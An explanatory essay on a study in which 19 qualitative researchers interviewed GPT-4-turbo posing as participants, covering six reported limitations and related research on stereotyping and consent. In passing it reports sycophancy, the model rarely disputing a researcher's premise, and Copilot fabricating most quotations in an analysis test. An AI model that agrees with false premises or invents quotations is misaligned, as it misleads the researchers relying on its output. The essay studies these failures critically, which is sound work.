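# Shivani Kapania's critique of language models as stand-ins for interview participants

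## The study: 19 researchers interview a language model

A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. In recent years, some researchers and companies have proposed using LLMs in place of people in surveys, experiments and interviews. In *Simulacrum of Stories*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) tested the proposal for interviews with 19 researchers trained in interviewing. Each researcher interviewed an LLM that simulated someone they had studied. The researchers found much of the LLM's output familiar, but they named six limitations, and most advised against using an LLM as the main source of research data.

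Five researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh wrote the paper: Shivani Kapania, William Agnew, Motahhare Eslami, Hoda Heidari and Sarah Fox. They posted it as a preprint in September 2024 and presented it in 2025 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use and live with computers. The paper recommends caution about using language models in place of interview participants and, in most cases, advises against it. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Can Generative AI Replace Humans in Qualitative Research Studies?*, Heidari was blunter, saying "the high-level answer was no."

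### Interviews and personas

The study covers only semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares questions but adapts them to the answers, dropping some and following up on what the participant cares about. A survey can count how many drivers distrust an app, but researchers use this kind of interview to learn what a driver means by distrust and to hear things they did not know to ask about.

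Many people who use the method, including the five authors, are interpretivists. They hold that research on people studies the meanings people give their lives, and that researcher and participant produce this knowledge together. On this view, the conversation itself makes part of the knowledge, so even a correct guess at the participant's answers would leave something out. If an interview only retrieved facts the participant already knew, a machine that predicted the answers well enough might do the same job, and testing could settle whether it did.

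To make an LLM answer as a particular person, the user describes that person in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation starts. The description is the persona, and an LLM answering research questions under one is a simulated participant. The same model can simulate a taxi driver or a schoolteacher from a few sentences of description, and the quality of each simulation depends heavily on what the model's training data contained about such people.

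The appeal of using LLMs in place of participants is mostly practical. Recruiting people takes time and money, while an LLM answers immediately at little cost. Advocates also hope to gather more diverse data and to spare participants research that might harm them. The paper's opening example is Synthetic Users, a start-up that in 2023 offered user research "without the users". All of this rests on the assumption that a model trained on enough text has learned a wide range of human behaviour and can mimic it closely.

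Kapania came to this question after studying how machine-learning teams handle data in high-stakes settings and how they choose the people who label it. Kapania did that work at Google Research in Bangalore between 2020 and 2023, then began a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. Two papers Kapania wrote with other co-authors are closely related to this one.

Kapania, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm categorizing LLM as a productivity tool*, surveyed 50 HCI researchers who used LLMs in their work and interviewed 16. The researchers used them at every stage, from finding ideas to writing papers. They could describe the ethical problems but often addressed them only partly, or not at all, in their own projects. Many said that other priorities came first, or that they had little control over models built by others.

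AI developers also use the persona technique. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten experts in responsible AI and 19 practitioners who build generative AI, a different group from the 19 researchers. The practitioners used one model to produce data for training or testing another, and some gave the first model a persona. They mostly checked the results by eye. One practitioner, who wanted test material reflecting stereotypes about various social groups, found that "all the responses were about tacos" because a single example mentioning Mexican food had been leaking into the prompts. Many said that synthetic data depicted smaller populations badly.

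### The sessions

Kapania and her co-authors held the sessions between March and June 2024. They recruited researchers through social networks, direct emails, their university's forums and campus flyers, and gave each one a $45 gift card. Seventeen of the 19 had at least three years of qualitative research experience. Sixteen worked in academia, two in industry and one at a non-profit, all in the United States. Their research topics included gig work, remote learning, activism and assistive technology for older adults.

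The researchers are well placed to spot a shallow interview. Kapania and her co-authors acknowledge that they may also have volunteered because they already had opinions about LLMs, and most were sceptical at the start. Alice (all the names are pseudonyms) doubted that "something several degrees removed from the source" would reveal much about human behaviour. The sample barely represents companies that want a quick, rough answer about a product, which are presumably the customers a firm like Synthetic Users is after.

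Sessions lasted up to 90 minutes. The researcher first described a recent interview study and talked about LLMs in general. The researcher then used the interview probe, a simple tool that Kapania and colleagues had built for interviewing a simulated participant and reflecting on the experience. It had a box for the system prompt, an area for the interview and a viewer for past conversations. The researcher filled in a prompt template with the topic and a description of the participant. The template instructed the model to answer as that person in a semi-structured interview, to include lived experience and anecdotes where they fitted, to give details rather than generalities, and to avoid bullet points.

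For the next 30 to 45 minutes, the researcher asked the model questions from the original study, changing them as needed and thinking aloud. Each researcher had brought an anonymised transcript of a real interview from that study and kept it open. At the end, the researcher compared the two interviews for depth, flow and insight, then discussed the ethics and whether LLMs might be useful anywhere in such research. Working from a familiar study was a sensible choice, because someone who has spent months asking about care homes, for example, is better able to judge the model's answers about them.

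The probe used only GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model that Kapania and her coauthors chose for its performance as of February 2024. They did not fine-tune the model, which means training it further and might have fitted it to a particular group, or give the researchers extensive training in writing personas, because they wanted to see what people would do unaided. They say they were not benchmarking models. A complaint about an answer could therefore reflect a problem with LLMs in general, with this model, or with a persona written by a beginner, and the study cannot show which.

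The sessions produced 1,611 minutes of recordings. The preprint reports 179 turns of conversation under 44 system prompts, where a turn is one question and the model's reply.

| | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per researcher | 9.4 | 4 | 20 |
| Personas per researcher | 2.36 | 1 | 6 |
| Words per reply | 356.5 | 33 | 679 |

The 19 researchers used 44 prompts, or 2.32 each, slightly below the mean in the preprint. Half of the prompts included a work history, 20 a location, 19 an age and 14 a race or ethnicity. Some added biographical details, such as that one of Henri's personas lived alone and enjoyed surfing. Dividing turns by prompts gives about four questions per simulated participant, which is very short for an interview, so the researchers were comparing a whole human transcript with something closer to the opening of one.

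The authors analysed their interviews with the 19 researchers using reflexive thematic analysis, a method developed by Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke. One author read the transcripts repeatedly and attached short labels, called codes, to passages, producing 638 codes at first. The team then met to debate interpretations and group the codes into themes. Because the method treats themes as something the analyst makes, the authors did not calculate a rate of agreement between coders. They say their interpretivist outlook shaped the questions they asked and how they read the answers. The paper usually reports what "several" or "most" researchers thought rather than giving numbers, so readers often cannot tell whether four people or twelve held a view.

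### Familiar answers

The sceptics were surprised by how closely some of the model's replies matched their own findings. Henri studied older adults' use of assistive technology, and some of the replies about senior care homes, especially about residents' lack of say over their routines and activities, were very close to what older people had told him. Nadia, who studied how people represent their identity on social media, also saw replies that fitted her findings and no glaring factual errors, though she worried that the loss of context would make them hard to interpret. The similarity made her think about her own methods. She had often recruited through social media, which misses people who are seldom online. A model trained mostly on online text is likely to miss the same people, which may explain some of the match.

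The researchers' judgement is still useful evidence, because they were specialists comparing the model's answers with a real transcript, and most had expected little. But they all knew which text came from a machine, which may have made them judge it more harshly. They also knew what their human participants had said before they wrote the persona and chose the questions, which may have steered the model towards familiar ground. The first bias would make the model look worse and the second would make it look better, and the study measures neither. The study records expert judgement, whereas a test of accuracy would have to put the same questions to real people and to simulated versions of them, and score how closely the answers match.

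Several researchers admired how detailed the replies were. Laila found them "detailed in a way that makes actual sense, not like gibberish." Many attributed this to the system prompt, since the template had asked for detail. Mario, who studied how AI professionals engage with ethics, was less impressed. "You can have detail without depth," he said, and complained of "drowning" in detail.

The model's thoroughness also changed how the researchers interviewed. With a person, a researcher usually spends the first few minutes building rapport, then draws the story out gradually. Because the model tended to give a comprehensive answer to the first question, the researchers skipped the rapport and asked narrower, more pointed questions than usual.

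### Cameron's two students

Cameron, who studied how people perceive algorithmic decision-making, was among the researchers initially impressed, and she began to consider whether the approach might work for her own interviews. Her first persona was an 18-year-old Latina from Southeast Texas who had a low income, had just been admitted to an Ivy League university, and would be in the first generation of her family to attend college. Cameron described the second persona only as a college applicant with an Ivy League place, because she wanted to imitate a researcher who knows little about participants before meeting them.

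The student with no specified demographics had started preparing early, with substantial resources, extracurricular activities and strong family support. This student's main difficulty was balancing schoolwork with deadlines. The answers for the Latina student were quite different, and Cameron saw in them a "deficit framing" of the student's community that left out its strengths.

She concluded that the model was reinforcing stereotypes about both students. The unmarked student's story was based on the assumption that admission rewards merit, which many of Cameron's human participants disputed. She also thought the answers were so comprehensive that someone reading them could easily decide there was no need to recruit any people.

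This is a weak experiment because the two personas differ in ethnicity, region, income and family education all at once, so nobody can tell which of these changed the answers. And a real low-income student may well describe fewer resources than a rich one. Cameron's objection carries weight because she had interviewed the people in question during her fieldwork, knew how they talked about merit, and could see what the model's version lacked. Researchers who haven't done such interviews are the most likely to find a simulated participant tempting, but they have nothing to compare its answers with.

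Giving the model a fuller description does not obviously help. Nolan, who studied the transport needs of people with mobility challenges, wrote an extensive background for his persona and found that the model "repeated the persona back to me". He found this amusing but not very useful. Kapania and her co-authors found related cases when they went through the 179 turns. In one of Esme's interviews, the reply tied the importance of seeing oneself in the media directly to being non-binary and Black. In one of Nico's, the reply presented an opinion on remote learning as if it followed from being a 45-year-old sophomore. The researchers pointed out that people do not always talk this way, and that a participant may describe an experience at length without saying which part of their identity it relates to.

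## Six limitations the researchers reported

After several turns of conversation, the researchers began to see where the model's answers differed from those of the people they had interviewed. Kapania and colleagues sorted the researchers' objections into six limitations. Some concern the quality of the text, while others concern research method or ethics and depend much less on how well the model writes.

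### Low palpability

Researchers complained that the model's answers lacked palpability, meaning concrete detail about particular people, places, events and motives. Sophia, who studied gig work, got an answer that mentioned an "unsafe neighborhood" with almost no context. To analyse how gender and race affect workers' safety, Sophia needed to know which neighbourhood it was and who felt unsafe there. Mario compared the model's answers to "spark notes for an interview", after the study guides that students read instead of the book.

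The model's answers also stuck to the question. Daria's ride-sharing drivers often enriched the data by wandering into stories about particular incidents, such as a car breaking down on a Saturday evening. An artist told Esme that his creative process "really kicks off when I do a bunch of mushrooms". Esme knew this was true of many artists in the study, but doubted a machine would ever disclose it. One of Henri's participants had cried while talking about the loss of her son and husband, and Henri saw nothing like that from the model.

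Some researchers managed to get anecdotes from the model, then questioned whether they were valid. An invented account of a breakdown on a Saturday can be as vivid as a real one, but researchers can't learn from it what happens to drivers. Kapania and colleagues suggest that training models to be polite and harmless may have made the answers bland. That is plausible, but a study of a single model cannot confirm it.

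### Ambiguous epistemic position

A speaker's epistemic position is their relationship to what they describe and how they came to know it. The researchers often could not tell whose position a model's answer represented. This is a methodological problem because they interpret an account partly by knowing who is giving it.

Elliot, who studied workers' views of AI in the workplace, found that the simulated worker's answers mixed in management's perspective. The answers listed benefits that "managers are sold on" but that workers don't necessarily experience. Daria noticed that single answers combined points that several drivers had made separately. She called the result a "simulacrum of stories that people shared", and the paper's title comes from that phrase.

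A real worker may also repeat the company line, but the researcher can ask where the worker heard it and weigh it against the worker's pay and relations with the boss. Elliot had relied on this kind of context to interpret the human interviews.

The researchers also did not know what data the model was trained on. Sophia pointed out that answers about gig work could differ a lot depending on whether the training data came from Uberpeople.net, a forum for drivers, or from the testimonials on Uber's own website. Nikita, who studied activism, asked what period the answers reflected, since an activist's account is specific to its moment and the model might be averaging accounts from different years.

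The model's answers also depended on how questions were worded. When Daria asked about experiences with the information in the app instead of "transparency concerns", the tone of the answers changed. Other researchers saw small changes in phrasing turn a negative outlook into a positive one. But people also respond to leading questions, and nobody tried the same rewordings on human participants, so the sessions don't show how much more sensitive to wording the model was than a person.

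### Amplified researcher positionality

Positionality is how researchers' identity, background and assumptions shape their findings. It affects ordinary interviews too. Yue found that how much detail deaf participants gave about their challenges depended on whether Yue came across as a hearing person who knew little sign language or as someone familiar with it. Interpretivist researchers expect this and take it into account.

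A researcher has much more influence over a simulated participant than over a real one. The researcher chooses the participant's traits by writing the persona, and can repeat a question until an answer fits. The researchers worried that this would invite confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. "You get to dictate who you're talking to," Sophia said, adding that in real interviews nobody can request only immigrants from Ghana in their mid-thirties. This overstates the contrast a little, because researchers often recruit by nationality and age, but they cannot write a recruit's biography or discard the recruit's answer and ask for another.

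Researchers from outside a community are the most likely to be misled by a model's account of it. Nadia observed that a researcher with no experience of a community might not recognise a stereotype of it, and Esme likened such work to "parachute science", in which researchers arrive with a shallow understanding of the place. Insiders are better at spotting the errors, but they can find the responses unpleasant to read. Laila found it "creepy and disingenuous" when the model presented itself as a person who shared her experiences.

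### Foreclosed consent and agency

One limitation is mainly ethical. A person who agrees to an interview can still dispute a question, refuse to answer it or change the subject, but the researchers rarely saw the model do any of these.

Daria began the original study assuming that ride-sharing apps gave drivers too little information. Some drivers disagreed, and one said, "I get all the information I need about my work history." The model rarely challenged a premise unless the researcher told it to. Esme compared this to improvised comedy, where performers have to accept whatever their partner says. Her human participants contradicted her all the time. AI researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user sycophancy. It also damages the method, because someone needs to object when a study is built on a wrong assumption. Daria conceded that people who know a study is about an app's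 problems may also tailor their answers to that.

Interview participants can also refuse to answer. Sophia once asked a gig worker about a practice he was reluctant to discuss, could tell that he knew more than he was saying, and respected his reluctance. A model might answer the same question freely, perhaps drawing on what other workers had written online without expecting a researcher to use it. Several researchers were uneasy about that lack of consent.

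People also come to interviews for their own reasons. Nico's students were unhappy with remote learning and saw the interview as a chance to say so. Nico adopted some of their terms. Nikita expressed the same wish as a participant might: "I wanna talk, I wanna be heard."

### Erasure of community perspectives

Erasure here means leaving out a group's own view of itself. This is a fault in the text, and it is also an ethical problem when the group already has little say in how others describe it.

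Laila, who studied Black creators on YouTube, noticed that the model used stereotypically Black names when the topic involved Black history. Esme got answers full of what she called tropes, "like representation and freedom", which she thought would not resonate with a Black artist working in the Southeast. Harper and Alice, who studied AI developers and investors, said the model's answers captured the "contours of the community" but not how people deep inside it think.

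The model also left out what people admit reluctantly. Henri had interviewed occupational therapists who worked with Alzheimer's patients. At first they gave him the "best practice response" that they try not to separate people with dementia from other residents. On the fourth day they told him they had to separate them during many activities. Henri thought the model could reproduce the first answer but not the second.

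That may be right, but the sessions didn't test it fairly. The therapists themselves began with the official answer and needed days to move past it, while the simulated interviews usually ended after a few questions. Nobody tried a long simulated interview to see whether the answers changed.

### Independent evidence on flattening

The complaint about stereotypes is the easiest of the six to check with numbers. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, compared models with 3,200 people in the United States. It covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age, disability, and combinations of race and gender. For each identity, members of the group answered as themselves, outsiders answered as they imagined a member would, and models answered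 with instructions to speak from a member's perspective. The nine questions all took free-text answers, which makes the study closer to an interview than a multiple-choice survey would be. Each source gave 100 responses per group.

One of the two problems the study tested is misportrayal, in which a model's answers resemble outsiders' imitations of a group more than the group's own answers. Wang and colleagues expected it because online text rarely records who wrote it, so a phrase like "blind person" often comes from someone who can see. They used six measures of similarity on four models, giving 24 comparisons for a single question and 48 for a pair. For three of the identities, the table shows in how many comparisons the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations.

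| Persona | "What is it like to be…" (of 24) | Political opinions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |

When one model was prompted to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer opened with regret that it could not "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to rephrase something positively. The six measures all use the same answers, so the counts are weaker evidence than they appear. For many identities, members and outsiders also did not differ significantly, so it means little in those cases that a model is closer to one group.

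Flattening means that a model's answers vary less than a group's real answers do. All four models gave less varied answers than people on every question, by nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five points on a rating scale. Some of this gap could come from the rater, because people rated their own answers while GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers, but measures taken directly from the text also showed less variety in the models' answers. When asked what it is like to be non-binary, the models kept returning to how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored, while one human participant explained that he/him and they/them were both fine.

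Two remedies helped somewhat. Giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", often brought its answers closer to those of group members. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, increased variety, but GPT-4 began producing nonsense before its answers were as varied as people's on most measures.

Wang and colleagues got these results in July and August 2023 with models that are now old (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B). They predicted that both problems would persist as long as developers trained models to predict ordinary online text, and newer work partly supports this. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) compared answers from eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with real answers to American opinion surveys to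 test whether a model told that someone is Black and Republican uses both facts. In 75–82% of cases, depending on the model, one trait alone explained the errors in the model's answers better than the two combined. The figure for GPT-4o-mini was 78%, compared with about 40% expected from a model that combined traits perfectly and about 84% from one that always dropped a trait. GPT-5.5 was about a third more accurate than GPT-4o-mini but dropped traits about as often.

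Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that simulated answers within a group were more spread out than real ones, which contradicts the older study by Wang's team. The difference in format may explain this. Rennard and Xypolopoulos mostly asked a model to distribute 1,000 imaginary respondents across the options of a survey question, while Wang's team collected separate paragraphs, which are more like interview answers.

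Naming a group in the prompt can even make a model's simulation of that group worse. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open-weight models rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. Adding a demographic profile to the prompt moved the ratings closer to those of real people in majority groups and further from those of people in minority groups. Rating a text is a much narrower task than describing a life, but the result supports Laila's and Esme's doubts about what a model does with a label like "Black artist".

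### Delegitimised qualitative research

The last limitation concerns the profession and its relations with the people it studies. Several researchers said that colleagues already regard interviews as less rigorous than quantitative work. Sophia had met reviewers who agreed. She saw simulated participants as an attempt to show that "quantitative work can do what qualitative work does but faster." Others feared that the tools would encourage people to cut corners.

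The researchers also said that replacing participants with models would mean losing the relationships that grow out of research. Daria still talks to drivers, Esme follows artists on social media and Elliot works with union members. Yue feared that deaf people, who already have reason to expect misrepresentation, would trust researchers even less if some researchers began using a model in their place. Several of the 19 said they would distrust findings from a study that used simulated participants.

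All this is a prediction by people with a stake in the method, and the sessions could not test it. It is also the only worry that grows as the generated text improves, since nobody will be tempted to take shortcuts with a tool that writes badly.

### Why not fix the prompt?

The researchers objected to fixing some of these faults with further prompting, because someone who has to fix a participant's answers has already decided what the data should say. Sophia could have told the model to name the neighbourhood, and Daria could have told it to argue. But if Sophia keeps prompting until the neighbourhood sounds right, the answer reflects her own idea of an unsafe neighbourhood, and a reader cannot learn from it whether that idea was correct. Interviewers also press people for detail, but a driver's reply depends on what happened to the driver.

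The objection is weaker if the researcher fixes the prompt in advance and checks the output against real interviews, because the interviews then provide a test of the prompt. But a prompt can pass one check and fail another. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) simulated survey respondents from several countries with four open-weight models. When the persona gave only a country, the differences between countries were about two to five times their real size. Detailed personas usually matched each country's answers best, but they shrank the differences between countries to 14–59% of their real size. Part of that shrinkage may come from the study's design, since the researchers drew the personas' details without regard to country. Still, a researcher who checked only the match within each country would have picked the prompt that shrank the differences between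 countries most.

### Uses some researchers would allow

As a thought exercise, Kapania and colleagues asked the researchers whether simulated participants might suit some purposes better than others. They suggested three purposes, but raised objections to each and reached no consensus on any.

One limitation concerned using models to teach interviewing. A beginner could practise follow-up questions on a model without wasting a real participant's time. But Daria had to prompt the model three times before it gave enough context to be useful, which is poor preparation for talking to a person. Much of an interviewer's skill is also in managing emotions, including their own. Jasmine worried that students would learn to skip building rapport, interrupt and ignore body language.

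Most of the researchers thought piloting was the best use of a model, especially where participants for a trial run are hard to find. A model can show roughly what kind of answer a question invites. Mario warned that it could also keep a researcher focused on directions that real participants would never have suggested. Uniform answers are a drawback in piloting too, and some researchers who tried an early rehearsal tool described in *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026) asked for more variety. Wang and colleagues also consider pilot studies more defensible than replacing people outright.

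The most contested suggestion was to use models for sensitive or dangerous topics. Asking people to revisit discrimination or violence can harm them, and a simulation avoids that harm. Nadia doubted that a model could convey the experience of refugees, or of someone navigating gender identity at work, and others feared that a model would erase the accounts of exactly these people. Nikita suggested instead working with members of the community and learning how to have difficult conversations. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, by Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, gives some support to these doubts. It compared five open-source models with 193 people in a study of stereotypes and found that the models rated groups such as Black, gay and transgender women more negatively than the people did.

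Nadia did see a case for simulating hate groups, which she would not feel safe interviewing, to develop defences against them online. Silencing a hate group is not a concern in the way that silencing refugees might be. But the researchers had complained that the model's answers were sanitised and politically correct, and such answers would be of little use for planning a defence against extremists.

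## Why the authors think better models would not settle the matter

The 19 researchers tested a model from early 2024, and newer models may lack some of its faults. But Heidari said in an interview for Carnegie Mellon University's account of the study that human participants contribute nuances that LLM-based agents cannot, "no matter how good the technology is."

The claim that models will miss nuances is a prediction, so a later model that supplied them would refute it, and 19 sessions with one model cannot establish it. Kapania and colleagues are more careful. They advise against simulated participants only "in most cases" and attribute the six limitations to "today's LLMs". Their reasons for doubting that better models would be enough have little to do with missing nuance. They argue that a simulated interview gives the wrong kind of knowledge, harms the people it stands in for, and uses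 other people's writing without their consent. They mean these objections to hold even if the generated text is flawless.

### An earlier version of the argument

Agnew, one of the five authors, had already helped to distinguish faults that engineers might fix from those they could not. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 13 papers and three commercial products that proposed or tested replacing human participants with generative AI. Ten of the 16 favoured the idea, five were mixed and one was critical. Fourteen mentioned greater speed, eight lower costs, eight more diverse data and six protecting participants from harm.

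The practical obstacles are that models invent facts, go out of date when attitudes change, represent minority opinions badly and cannot supply measures such as reaction times. Agnew and colleagues grant that engineers may overcome all of these. But they think replacing participants with models also conflicts with the values of representation, inclusion and understanding, and that a better model would not remove this conflict. Representation means responding to participants' interests, and inclusion means giving participants some power over the work. Understanding depends on the researcher being able to imagine being in the participant's place.

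The point about inclusion is hard to dispute, since a simulated participant cannot report an unethical experiment to a regulator, however good its answers are. But Agnew and colleagues also say that substitution might be acceptable if participants helped set the agenda, supervised their simulated substitutes and had some means of redress. So by calling the conflict "intrinsic", they mean that a better model alone won't remove it, though a different arrangement between researchers and participants might.

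To explain understanding, Agnew and colleagues imagine a laboratory where people compare two website designs and rate their preference from one to seven. One night an alien nudges the mouse and enters a two. The researcher cannot count this as a preference for the first design, because there is no reason to think the alien had a preference. With human participants, the researcher assumes that anyone who enters a two does so for roughly similar reasons. An LLM is less foreign than the alien because it learned from human text, but they think this assumption is still weak for an LLM.

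An obvious reply is that if the alien's ratings consistently matched people's, a company could use them to choose a website without knowing whether the alien preferred anything. The ratings would predict which designs people liked without explaining why, but for some companies that would be enough.

### An answer with nobody behind it

Kapania and colleagues make a related argument about interviews, which runs roughly as follows:

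1. An interview account is knowledge of the interpretivist kind because a particular person, with a particular place in the world, makes it together with an interviewer.
2. No such person produces a simulated participant's answer.
3. So the answer is not that kind of knowledge, even if everything in it is true.

To support the first premise, they cite work in their own tradition. According to this work, participants are not "vessels of answers" for the researcher to tap, and in a community project much of the knowledge comes from relationships researchers build before the interviews begin.

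They also draw on the feminist theorist Donna Haraway, whose *Situated Knowledges* (1988) attacked the ideal of objectivity as a view from no particular position, calling it "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". Haraway still thought some accounts were better than others, and argued that people get closer to objectivity by seeing from a definite position and being answerable for what they see. Kapania and colleagues think LLMs perform a version of the god trick, because nobody can locate the person whose experience an answer is supposed to report. Eleanor Drage, who studies AI ethics at Cambridge, described the output in Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?* as "basically 1,000 people rolled up into one".

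These objections do not depend on how accurate the model is. Even if a model produced, word for word, what one of Daria's drivers would have said about a breakdown, its answer could not replace an interview, because no driver decided to tell Daria the story or reacted to her next question. A human actor improvising as a driver would fail for the same reason, however well the actor understood drivers. The argument therefore does not depend on whether machines can think.

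This means no future test result can refute the argument, but it also limits whom the argument can persuade. A company that wants to know which of two labels confuses its customers has no reason to accept the first premise, because it wants the right answer, whatever the source. Researchers who treat interviews mainly as reports of fact also have less reason to accept it, and Kapania and colleagues do little to persuade them.

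The second premise also needs some care. Haraway wrote that a viewpoint need not belong to an organic body, and discussed learning to see from the point of view of "our own machine". A satellite camera has a position, and so does an LLM, because a company trained it on certain text up to a certain date and then adjusted how it responds. Kapania and colleagues accept something like this when they write that models carry the assumptions of their producers. But an LLM's position is different from the one its persona suggests, so researchers who prompt it to play a driver still can't claim to have interviewed one. They can still interview a model to learn about the model, which is mostly how Alice, Amir and Nico thought LLMs might be useful.

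### The surrogate effect

Atanasoski and Vora (2019), in *Surrogate Humanity*, argue that robots, AI and other technologies serve as surrogates for human workers in an economy shaped by racism and patriarchy. Their examples range from sex robots and military drones to sharing-economy platforms. The technology still depends on badly paid workers, although its promoters say it will free people from degrading work. Companies hide these workers' labour so that the machine appears to run by itself.

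Kapania and colleagues argue that using an LLM to simulate participants from a community displaces the voices of the people in it. LLMs also rely on a global workforce that labels data, moderates content and corrects errors, often for low pay. The benefits go mostly to the companies that own the models, while the people whose knowledge and labour went into them get little back. The authors conclude that replacing participants in this way entrenches exploitation and erasure.

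It is unclear how much of this critique applies when the simulation doesn't take the place of a human interview. *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* describes using simulated participants for practice. A doctoral student who rehearses questions this way before starting fieldwork still interviews everyone the study planned to include, so the rehearsal doesn't replace any human participants.

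A small charity that cannot afford interviews, and would otherwise guess what its clients need, is a harder case. A simulation replaces no interviews this year, but a charity that believes it has heard from its clients has less reason to find money for interviews next year. Cameron saw how easily fluent answers could make recruitment look unnecessary. The sessions provide no data on whether simulations lead to fewer interviews.

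The complaints about labour and profit apply in both cases, since poorly paid workers labelled the data whatever the student or the charity does with the model. But they apply equally when a researcher uses an LLM to tidy a transcript, and they applied to the interview probe, which ran on GPT-4-turbo. They are good reasons to demand better conditions for data workers, or perhaps to avoid commercial LLMs, but they are no special reason to avoid simulated participants who don't displace real ones.

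The theory also applies only loosely to interviews. Atanasoski and Vora write about work that society looks down on, whereas qualitative researchers usually prize what participants tell them. Atanasoski and Vora also believe engineers could develop technology without maintaining these hierarchies. So even on their account, the harm comes from how people build and use machines, and some ways of simulating a participant could be less harmful than others.

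### Consent from the people in the training data

Interviewers ask permission before using what someone tells them. A simulated participant's answers derive from text that other people wrote, much of it online, and nobody asked those people whether their writing could be used for interviews. Kapania and colleagues call these people data subjects and argue that generating interviews from their writing risks undermining their autonomy.

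The authors take a demanding idea of consent from the philosopher Tom Beauchamp. For Beauchamp, real consent is autonomous authorisation, which means a person has to voluntarily authorise the research and not just be told about it. Posting on a public forum does not meet that standard. The authors also cite a 2018 study of Twitter users by Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes, in which many participants said researchers should not be able to use tweets without explicit consent. Users often did not know that researchers used their posts.

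OpenAI says that training on publicly available internet material is fair use, an exception in American copyright law. Kapania and colleagues reply that such training may be lawful, at least for now, and still fail to respect the people who wrote the text.

Their main example is Reddit, which in 2024 gave Google and OpenAI real-time access to its posts under contract. Workers might use a forum there to discuss ways of resisting an employer. A researcher interviewing a simulated worker could uncover and publish those tactics, although the workers never meant to share them with researchers. Someone browsing Reddit could also publish them, but would be able to see that they came from a real discussion and decide to leave them out. A researcher reading an LLM's answer may not know where the tactics came from. The paper reports no such exposure from the 19 sessions, so this remains a possible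 harm.

Taken literally, the consent argument would rule out much more than simulated interviews. A researcher who asks an LLM to summarise an article or polish an abstract also benefits from the work of people who never gave permission. The authors could answer that a simulated interview, unlike an abstract, presents somebody's life as research data. This narrower version is more convincing. It would still count against many studies of social media posts collected without permission, but the authors would probably accept that, given their use of Fiesler and Proferes.

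A model built from interviews with people who had agreed to be simulated would avoid much of the objection, but not all of it by Beauchamp's standard. Someone who agreed to a simulation that answers questions about politics has not obviously authorised questions about their divorce, and cannot step in to end the conversation. The underlying LLM would still have learned to write from other people's text.

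### Advice for researchers who go ahead

Kapania and colleagues compare simulated participants to disability simulation, in which designers try to put themselves in a disabled person's place, for example by wearing a blindfold. Disability scholars have long objected that this produces unrealistic and reductive ideas about disabled people's lives. A designer who wears a blindfold for ten minutes learns what it is like to lose their sight suddenly, but even a better blindfold wouldn't show them how someone who has been blind for 20 years gets to work.

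The comparison is a useful warning about false confidence, but it is unfair to LLMs in one respect. Their training data includes at least some writing by blind people, while wearing a blindfold provides no information from them. More of that writing might improve the simulation, although models also learn about blindness from sighted people, as Wang's team noted.

For researchers who still find simulated participants appealing, the authors discuss three considerations: model selection, transparency and validation. When selecting a model, they urge caution about drawing conclusions from a simulated member of a minority group without strong evidence that the training data includes text from the group, not just about it. Researchers using GPT-4-turbo had no way to check this. *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?* notes that many models are open and can run on a researcher's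 own computer. This gives researchers more control, but downloading a model does not by itself reveal what text its developers trained it on.

The authors want researchers to disclose any use of simulated participants, including in pilot studies. They doubt that disclosure alone would achieve much, because it can leave other people to find the problems.

For validation, they suggest member checking, in which researchers take their findings back to the community for correction. This is the most useful of the three checks and the most awkward. Members have to read invented accounts of lives like their own, which may distress them, and then tell the researcher what is wrong. A team that can find people willing to do this could usually have interviewed them instead, so the check cancels much of the effort that simulation was meant to save.

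Kapania and colleagues warn that they are not offering these considerations to justify the practice, and that none of them resolves the deeper questions about knowledge. Even if a community approved every line of a simulated interview, the researchers would still not have interviewed anyone.

### The dispute over AI in qualitative analysis

Qualitative researchers are having a similar argument about whether to use LLMs to analyse interviews with real people. *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025) is an open letter from 419 researchers in 32 countries. Its five authors include Braun and Clarke, who developed the method that Kapania's team used on its own transcripts. The authors argue that generative AI does not belong in reflexive analysis, which requires a human researcher who has a position and reflects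 on it. They also object on grounds of social and environmental justice.

The letter concerns LLMs as analysts rather than as participants, and this affects which replies are relevant here. When an LLM analyses a real interview, someone can check its work against the transcript. In a separate test led by Jowsey, Microsoft's Copilot analysed interviews with parents and practitioners and fabricated seven of the eight quotations it gave. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (De Paoli, 2025) attributes this to the design of the test, which gave Copilot all the material and all the steps at once. De Paoli repeated the analysis with GPT-4o in smaller steps and checked 21 of the 273 quotations it produced. All 21 were in the transcripts, although the model had shortened four. The sample is small and comes from one dataset, but it is a proper check on the earlier result. Nobody can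 run this check on a simulated driver, because there is no original transcript.

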